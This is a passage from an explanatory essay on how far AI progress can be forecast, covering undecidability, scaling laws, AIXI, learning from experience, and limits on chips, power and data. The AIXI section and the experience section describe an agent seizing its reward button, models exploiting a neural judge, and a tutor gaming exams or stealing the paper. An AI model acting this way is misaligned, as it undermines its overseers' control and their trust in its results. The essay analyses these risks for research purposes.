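A third kind of limit comes from the work of Turing, which Popper drew on. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a program, called Checker. A programmer could then write another, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if Checker's answer is "halts", and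 halts if the answer is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Checker predicts, so Checker cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute, such as "gives the output 7 for some input", that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

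In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a test that could determine whether any program would harm people. They then described a program that runs another program, T, and does something harmful if T halts. If T itself is harmless, the combined program causes harm exactly when T halts. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They concluded that the problem of containing a superintelligence is uncomputable, because containment requires such a test.

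The proof applies only to a method that must work for any program. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, Turing's theorem allows an algorithm that gives the right answer for some programs. A checker can answer "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know" and never make a mistake. The theorem guarantees only that it will have to answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". His own 2019 proof of unpredictability relies instead on a gap in intelligence.

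Programs vary in how hard they are to predict. One that counts to a hundred and stops will clearly halt. Another might search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and halt if it finds any. For more than three centuries, nobody could have said for certain whether that program would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it will run forever, which no one could have learned by running it.

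Engineers can also write programs that they can check. Spacecraft programmers, for example, often forbid loops without a fixed limit. Neural networks, whose weights come from training, are harder to check. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, so it is easy to show that it will finish the word. Showing that the word will be harmless is much harder, because the network is large and the world is complex. Rice's theorem does not measure this difficulty.

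Of the six targets, undecidability therefore directly affects only particular actions, and it matters there mainly to people who want a guarantee covering every possible system. It does not affect a forecast that the largest training run will use four times as much compute next year.

No amount of compute would produce a checker that works for all programs. The halting problem is solvable in principle for a computer with finite memory, because the machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

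### When there is no shortcut

Even when a question has a computable answer, finding it may take as long as waiting for the event. An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without tracking it day by day. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems allow no such shortcut, and he called them computationally irreducible. One of his examples is Rule 30, a simple rule that turns a row of black and white cells into the next row. The middle column of the pattern these rows form looks random, and Wolfram knew no general way to find, say, its millionth cell without computing the rows before it.

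More compute helps a forecaster predict an irreducible system if the forecaster has more of it than the system does. A computer a hundred times as fast as the system can simulate a day of its behaviour in about 14 minutes. But if everyone had abundant compute, the AI systems would run faster too, and the forecaster would gain no lead. Nobody could get ahead of the world's largest computer by running its program on a smaller one.

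Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common is a conjecture, and it concerns exact behaviour. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable on a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells in systems like Rule 30 into blocks and looked for simpler rules that correctly predicted a coarser version of the pattern. They found such rules even for some systems that can carry out any computation. If AI development resembles those systems, irreducibility would prevent exact forecasts of particular inventions and actions but might leave input trends, average test performance and even the overall speed of progress predictable. Nobody has shown that AI development has such a coarse description, so forecasters have to look for one in the data.

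## What would unlimited compute and data do to an AI system?

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI researchers have to such a coarse description. They relate a language model's error to little more than its size and the amount of text it learned from, so one can set either quantity to infinity and calculate the error that remains.

### The Chinchilla formula at infinity

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the best-known scaling law from more than 400 models that they had trained. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People call the law the Chinchilla formula, after a larger model that the researchers then built to test their findings:

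loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p). A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token.

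E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a sample of text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow. Compute has no term of its own, but training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so more compute allows a larger model, more training text or both.

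The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

| | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14% |
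| Infinite model, same text | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 | 16% |
| Infinite model, infinite text | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 18% |

By this formula, making the model infinitely large would remove only about a third of the avoidable loss. Removing the rest would require more text, about twelve times as much for each halving of the data penalty.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since corrected the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure, fitted the formula again and put the floor at 1.82. With their constants, the three losses in the table become 1.97, 1.89 and 1.82, so an infinite model would remove about half of the avoidable loss instead of a third. One of the original researchers confirmed that the first fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Stopping early had also made the results look far too certain, with one reported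 range so narrow that it would have required some 600,000 training runs. The published exponents were also rounded too coarsely. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another reconstruction, which gave a range more than forty times as wide but still supported the main practical finding, that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

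Extrapolating the formula to infinity is unsafe even with better fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in a simulated example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence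 for any particular floor on loss.

### Endless compute and a fixed amount of text

The formula describes models trained on each piece of text roughly once. A developer with spare compute could train a model on the same text many times, or train many models on it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help, with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, one seven-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on.

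The researchers first tried the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both steps helped at first, but past a certain point the models memorized more of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this approach was 3.75, and more compute would not have lowered it.

The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, which makes memorizing harder. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, along a curve that approaches 3.43 as model size goes to infinity.

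Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. The average of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single infinitely large model. Separately trained models probably learn different features of the same text, so their average uses more of those features. With adjusted settings, the estimated loss for an unlimited number of infinitely large models was 3.17.

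The usual approach would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that result. This figure comes from one extrapolation based on another, but five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each already did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage stayed about the same up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most tested. That is roughly a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

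Kim and colleagues thus got three different results for what unlimited compute can do with the same 200 million tokens: 3.75, 3.43 and 3.17. The differences came from better methods. Someone who knew that compute would become unlimited would still have had to guess which methods people would find, and Popper thought that sort of forecast was impossible.

In one of these methods, Kim and colleagues had a trained model generate new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the mixture. The new model predicted unseen text better than the first model did and roughly matched the 3.43 limit. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, so it must have helped the new model learn more from the original text.

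### AIXI, an agent with unlimited compute

If there were a best possible method, a forecaster could study it and ignore the inventions leading up to it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposed a candidate, a hypothetical agent called AIXI. Hutter noticed that unlimited compute makes some problems trivial, such as playing perfect chess, but not others, such as driving a car or surviving in nature. Nobody has stated those other problems precisely enough for a computer to work out the answer, and Hutter designed AIXI as an attempt to do so.

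The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It goes through every possible computer program and keeps those that would have produced everything it has observed so far. Each of these is a hypothesis about how the world works.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so that each additional bit halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore count for more.
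3. For every possible plan, it works out the total reward the plan would collect under each program, and averages these totals using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose AIXI must choose between two buttons, A and B, and only two programs fit its history. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives nothing. In the second, which is 13 bits long, A gives nothing and B gives a reward of 5. The first program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the expected reward is 8/9 for A and 5/9 for B. For a single press, AIXI would choose A. If B's reward in the second program were 10, it would choose B. Over many presses, it would also consider what it could learn by trying B early on.

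No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never finish and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Hutter described a limited version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs time on the order of t × 2^l, so each extra bit of allowed program length doubles the work.

Hutter proved that AIXI comes to predict the results of its own actions accurately in any world whose probabilities a program could compute. He also proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He expected AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense too, but did not prove it.

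His own examples show that compute cannot replace observation when nothing the agent has seen favours one answer over another. In one, the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and nothing indicates which action is which. However long it thinks, no agent can do well both in that world and in one with the outcomes swapped. In another, exactly one of many possible actions earns a reward, and failed attempts give no hint about which. Similarly, an agent with infinite compute trying to open a four-digit combination lock may have to try 9,999 wrong codes before the right one.

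### What AIXI believes and what it is paid for

Hutter later helped to weaken the case for his own agent in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper proved that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so the criterion doesn't rule out any agent. For any agent, even one that does nothing, some possible world rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else.

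They also examined AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it has observed anything. These weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't specify a language. The choice matters little for an agent that only predicts, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But it can matter enormously for an agent that acts, because the prior affects what the agent tries and therefore what it observes.

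Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" to demonstrate this. Such a prior can be built around any routine, and it makes AIXI 99 percent sure that departing from the routine means no reward ever again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI can expect at most about 0.0099 from departing, so it will keep to the routine as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. It will never find out that it is wrong, because it would have to depart from the routine to learn that. In a task where the agent must predict ones and zeros, such a prior could keep AIXI to a routine that gets one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. More compute would not help, and neither would more data from following the same routine.

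Such priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior, and an earlier attempt to find one had failed. A partial remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter point out that an exploring agent may have to try actions it already expects to be very damaging or dangerous, and some mistakes are permanent.

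AIXI's reward causes a different problem. Suppose its programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that AIXI would use its intelligence to get control of the button, since this earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) calls this problem wireheading and proposes an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what it should value, with a restriction on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper with the reward.

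The button is a case of Vingean uncertainty for a forecaster, since AIXI would predictably try to seize it once it learned that it could. The prior makes AIXI harder to forecast, because two copies with the same unlimited compute, reward and world could behave quite differently if they began with different priors. Even in theory, then, unlimited resources would not make every system behave the same way.

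It is unclear how much of this applies to real systems. In Hutter's mathematics, the agent is outside its environment, and nothing in the environment can read or alter its memory. A real AI system runs on chips that people can inspect, copy or switch off, and its developers train it by methods that are nothing like a search through all programs. AIXI is more useful for studying what unlimited compute would leave undecided than for predicting what a future chatbot would do.

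### Learning from experience

In the Chinchilla formula, even perfect performance means only predicting human text perfectly. A model that perfectly predicted the games of amateur chess players would predict their blunders too. Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of imitation probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because human writing does not contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. They also think any fixed way of generating artificial data will soon be too easy for an improving system. They propose that systems learn from experience, which can become harder and more informative as the system improves.

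AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is the clearest example. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used these suggestions to look further ahead. After each game, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had preferred and to predict the actual result. The better network made the next search stronger, which produced better training data. Because AlphaZero played against a copy of itself, its opponent was always strong enough to learn from.

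AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours from about 44 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero went on to play chess and Go in ways that human players then studied and copied. Silver and Sutton describe its improvement with larger networks, more experience and longer thinking as "potentially unlimited".

In chess, a developer can use compute to generate data. Buying more chips would therefore shrink the data penalty that even an infinitely large language model could not remove, and the scarcity of human text, which seems a firm limit in the Chinchilla formula, would not matter.

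Silver and Sutton expect the same approach to work far beyond games. They argue that if a human expert scores each proposal in advance, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, so they prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the system acts. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They say a system trained to reason like the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by making predictions and testing them, and an AI system would have to do the same.

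### Where nobody can check the answer automatically

This kind of learning is easy in chess and formal mathematics because a program can check the result quickly, with little compute and almost without error. Critics of the experience argument say that learning will stall where no such check exists. Silver and Sutton partly agree. They write that earlier systems like AlphaZero did not get from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones whose rewards are hard to define, but they think that systems able to act in the real world, on a computer or through laboratory equipment, can now do so.

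Language models have already learned from experience where software can check the answers. Silver and Sutton cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct results. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use another neural network as the judge in this training because they had found that a model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The work supports both the argument and the objection, because the method worked very well with a reliable check but the researchers did not trust it without one.

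Part of the difficulty is time, as with drug trials. At one second per check, a hundred million proofs take about three years on one computer, or a day on 1,200 computers. Running a hundred million trials of a teaching method in one school year would take a hundred million classrooms. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn a model of the world and plan with it, which would let it practise without waiting. This should work well for a new alloy, since physicists know most of the relevant laws. For a classroom, the system would first have to learn the model from data collected in real classrooms.

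The measurement may also be wrong. A tutor that learns from exam results may discover that drilling likely questions raises scores faster than teaching the language, or find a way to get the exam paper. This is wireheading again, on a smaller scale, and more compute makes the problem worse if it helps the system find such shortcuts. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to combine many signals into one reward, and letting users correct it when they are dissatisfied. Pupils who found that they could not order a meal in Madrid could then correct the tutor's reward. This would help less when users cannot judge the system's work, as when it advises on a country's pension policy, where the results arrive decades later and have many other causes.

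Despite this objection, AI systems could still become strong in such areas, because skills learned from proofs and programs, such as breaking a problem into parts or noticing a mistake, may also be useful for pension policy. The two sides differ mainly on how far these skills carry over. If they carry over well, unlimited compute would improve AI systems at almost everything. If they do not, progress would be very uneven, and forecasters could roughly predict where it would be fastest from how quickly and reliably a machine can check the results. But reasoning skill can't make up for missing observations. An agent couldn't learn from practising proofs how the pupils at a particular school will respond to a new teaching method.

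## How close to unlimited can compute, energy and data get?

No developer will ever have infinite compute, energy or data, but the supply of computing could grow enormously before it reached a physical limit. A lack of money, equipment or permission to build is more likely to limit developers first, perhaps around the end of this decade.

### Chips and the money to buy them

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Recent runs have taken around 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects runs of about 10^29 by 2030. A run of that size would have taken the largest computer cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

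The supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can outgrow the supply because each one uses only a small part of it, about 2.5 percent in 2025. If runs stopped getting longer and both growth rates continued, that share would double every year and reach 100 percent in a little over five years.

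Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a similar calculation for companies. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow little faster than chip production.

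To keep compute growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. It already spends close to $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 percent of world output. Seven doublings would take that past all of today's world output, so either the growth in compute slows or the world economy starts growing much faster.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculates that five companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in.

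Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and part of the rest is unrelated to data centres. These commitments make supply over the next few years easier to forecast. They help less with forecasting the early 2030s, because companies that need to borrow depend on what investors think of AI by then.

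Developers can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for much longer, either. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose that these together become four times as effective every year, that a run keeps whatever it started with, and that the model must be ready in two years:

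| Start of training | Months of training | Relative speed | Total effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| After 12 months | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| After 15 months | 9 | 5.7 | 51 |
| After 18 months | 6 | 8 | 48 |

Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth may then slow unless developers add chips faster.

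### Finding the electricity

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. New York State uses about as much at its peak. Ostrovsky (2026) projects in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. All American industry used 120 GW on average in 2025. A single training run might take 10 GW, more than the largest American power station can generate.

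Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find the power, mainly because electricity is cheap compared with chips. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but chips account for only about 40 percent of a data centre's power, so each H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts in all. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,500 a year, while the chip costs roughly $30,000. Its owner could pay three times the normal price for electricity and still spend less on five years of power than on the chip.

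Developers can therefore afford unusual sources of power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Solar panels could help, although today's batteries run down after a few hours. Developers could also use the existing grid when it has power to spare. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent. That cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Developers could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites linked by optical fibre, so it wouldn't need a single 10 GW power station.

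Critics of this view mostly accept that there is enough power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. Connecting a large site requires transformers, and *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the research institute NYU DRI, reports that the wait for them has grown from 2–2.5 years to 4–5 years. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026 face delays or cancellation.

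On-site gas power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but turbines are scarce too. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. It also reports that a data centre running on its own gas supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. A rich buyer can pay to move up the queue for turbines or transformers, but the total supply doesn't grow until manufacturers expand production.

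Local opposition is another obstacle. The IEA reports that communities are objecting to data centres over electricity prices and the environment. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

The evidence that data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. But from 2020 to 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average. Opponents can delay a data centre whether or not they are right about its effects, because the officials who grant permits often answer to local voters.

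Forecasts of how much power AI will use differ widely. Huq (2025) reported that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected more than 50 GW for AI in the United States by 2030. Eleven months later, Epoch AI's figure was 100 GW. Our World in Data reports that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of only 53 GW. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

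### How far the data can stretch

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, roughly 70 to 700 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate ten times as much text would last only 2.3 years longer. Epoch AI therefore thinks developers could use up the whole stock before 2030, despite the uncertainty about its size.

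Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, which would make it last another 2.3 years if models learned as much from them as from text. Developers can also generate data with models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's training on reasoning problems started from tens of millions of tokens of human data and produced trillions of tokens. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, they would produce 26 times Chinchilla's training text in a year.

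Developers are then using compute to make up for scarce data, as with AlphaZero's games. But Epoch AI warns that a language model may generate only data that reflects its earlier training, which would leave some abilities out of reach. Learning from experience avoids this problem to the extent that the results come from the world rather than from the model.

### Will any of them run short soon?

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found no compelling reason for growth in compute, energy or data to stop before 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, or a shortage of chips or power.

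*But won't we run out of data*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, gives a more general reason to expect scarcity to be temporary. People learn from much less data than AI systems do, so a data shortage should delay developers only until they invent more efficient methods. By a common estimate, a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. A person also uses about 100 watts, so 30 GW would be enough for 300 million people.

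Counting words exaggerates the difference, because children also learn by looking at things and handling them, and evolution has shaped their brains for learning. The argument still shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but we can't infer from it when researchers will achieve this in a machine. Kim and colleagues showed that smaller gains in efficiency are already possible.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) is a sceptical reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected a 100 GW computing cluster by 2030 and thought robots could collect whatever data was missing. The article argues that mass-producing an advanced product also means making more of all its components, which requires construction, approvals and people. It adds that much of the data AI systems still need is in people's heads, and "a computer can’t learn from what isn’t there".

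So far the sceptic looks right about the cluster, since the trend points to about 10 GW for the largest training run of 2030, a tenth of what Aschenbrenner expected. But all American AI data centres together could reach 100 GW by then, so energy has not held AI back as much as the article might suggest. Even Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The evidence favours several more years of rapid growth, followed by a slowdown unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

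### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, k × T × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough in principle to erase about 240 million bits. If an operation needs to erase only 1,000 bits, chips could become about 240,000 times as efficient before they reached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, a training run of 10^29 operations would take 80 megawatt-hours, about what eight American households use in a year. With H100s, the chips alone would use as much electricity for the same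 run as 1.8 million households use in a year.

At the recent rate of improvement, about 40 percent a year, chips would take 37 years to reach the limit. Today's kind of chip may stop improving well before then. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that found room for at least another 50-fold improvement, which would take about 12 years. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory go below it, but engineers have built only small prototypes of such machines.

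Energy also has a limit. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If AI's power use doubled every year from 30 GW, it would equal that amount in 22 years. We can therefore forecast with confidence that the doubling will stop before then, at least on Earth.

The speed of light limits how fast the parts of a computer can exchange results. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and about a third more slowly in optical fibre. A round trip by fibre between data centres 3,000 kilometres apart takes about 30 milliseconds, enough time for one H100 chip to perform 30 trillion operations. The chips can do other work while they wait, unless the next step depends on the reply. Adding chips therefore helps more with work that splits into independent parts than with a long chain of steps where each step depends on the last. More chips also take up more space, so signals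 have further to travel. In a computer the size of the Earth, a signal could make at most about twelve round trips a second between opposite sides.

### What would still be scarce

Even with all the compute, energy and data they could use, developers would still have to wait for physical experiments. For this reason, Epoch AI expects software and mathematics to advance faster than laboratory science. Any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is probably already in development. Better AI systems could reduce the time wasted on failed trials by choosing more promising drugs to test.

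Keeping compute abundant would also require new chip factories, since a supply that is ample for today's AI systems may be too small for the next ones. The factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Other parts of the supply chain can also run short. The IEA expects a shortage of fast memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

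Human decisions take time as well. According to the Nautilus article, CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years planning its next collider before building anything. AI systems could draft such plans and permit applications much faster. But the IEA reports that applications for data centres are already straining planning systems, and faster drafting would lengthen the queues if people still had to approve each application. Governments could let AI systems grant the permits, but people would have to agree to that first.

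### Why a shortage helps forecasters

When one input is much scarcer than the rest, it limits how much can be built, and a forecaster can largely ignore the others. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 GW of data centres, permits for 70 GW and grid connections for 40 GW, so it can run only 40 GW. The forecaster could overestimate the supply of chips by a factor of two and still get the right answer. If electrical transformers take four years to arrive, she can also use today's orders to estimate how much the grid will be able to connect four years from now.

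Now suppose developers find a cheap way to do without the grid. Capacity can then rise to 70 GW, until permits become the constraint. The forecaster's records of transformer orders no longer help her. She needs to know how local councils will vote, and she may have no data on that, because permits had never been the constraint.

Real shortages are less clear-cut because developers can partly replace one input with another, as when they use gas turbines instead of a grid connection. But the IEA's projections show the same pattern. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made very fast growth in data centres' electricity use less likely before 2030, despite the investment boom. It sees a greater chance of growth above its main projection after 2030, partly because investment may have relieved those bottlenecks by then.

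## How well can a model's abilities be forecast from its compute and data?

The Chinchilla formula estimates a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from how much compute and training text it will get. But people want to know whether the model can repair a program or pass an exam. To answer that, forecasters must also predict ability from loss, and they have had much less success with this second step.

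### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, shows how well the first step can go. The company trained a series of small models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain with infinite compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, the researchers extended this curve to GPT-4's full compute without using any early results. The predicted loss was very close to GPT-4's final loss.

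This is compatible with the finding by Mlodozeniec and Frei that such formulas extrapolate badly. They compared the compute needed to reach a given loss, while OpenAI predicted the loss for a given amount of compute. The curve is nearly flat at its far end, so a forecaster can be almost right about the loss and still be wrong by a large factor about the compute.

OpenAI also forecast what share of a set of short programming exercises GPT-4 would solve, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

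In another test, models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome suggested the opposite. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases where small models showed no sign of an ability and larger ones had it. They called such abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25 percent, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing. Models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

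Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. The chance of full success is then the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
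| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy on each step rises by the same amount from row to row, but anyone who sees only the right-hand column will think the ability appeared suddenly in the last two rows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly.

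Small tests can miss a weak ability. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving each problem has about a 90 percent chance of solving none out of 100. With 10,000 problems, it would probably solve about ten, and researchers could begin to plot how the success rate changes with compute and data.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster should predict the accuracy on each step and then convert it into accuracy on the whole task. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for each step is 95 percent and might be wrong by 2 percentage points either way, the forecast for a ten-step task ranges from 48 to 74 percent, and for a hundred-step task from less than 0.1 to almost 5 percent. The forecaster must also know roughly how many steps a task has and whether the model can correct its own mistakes.

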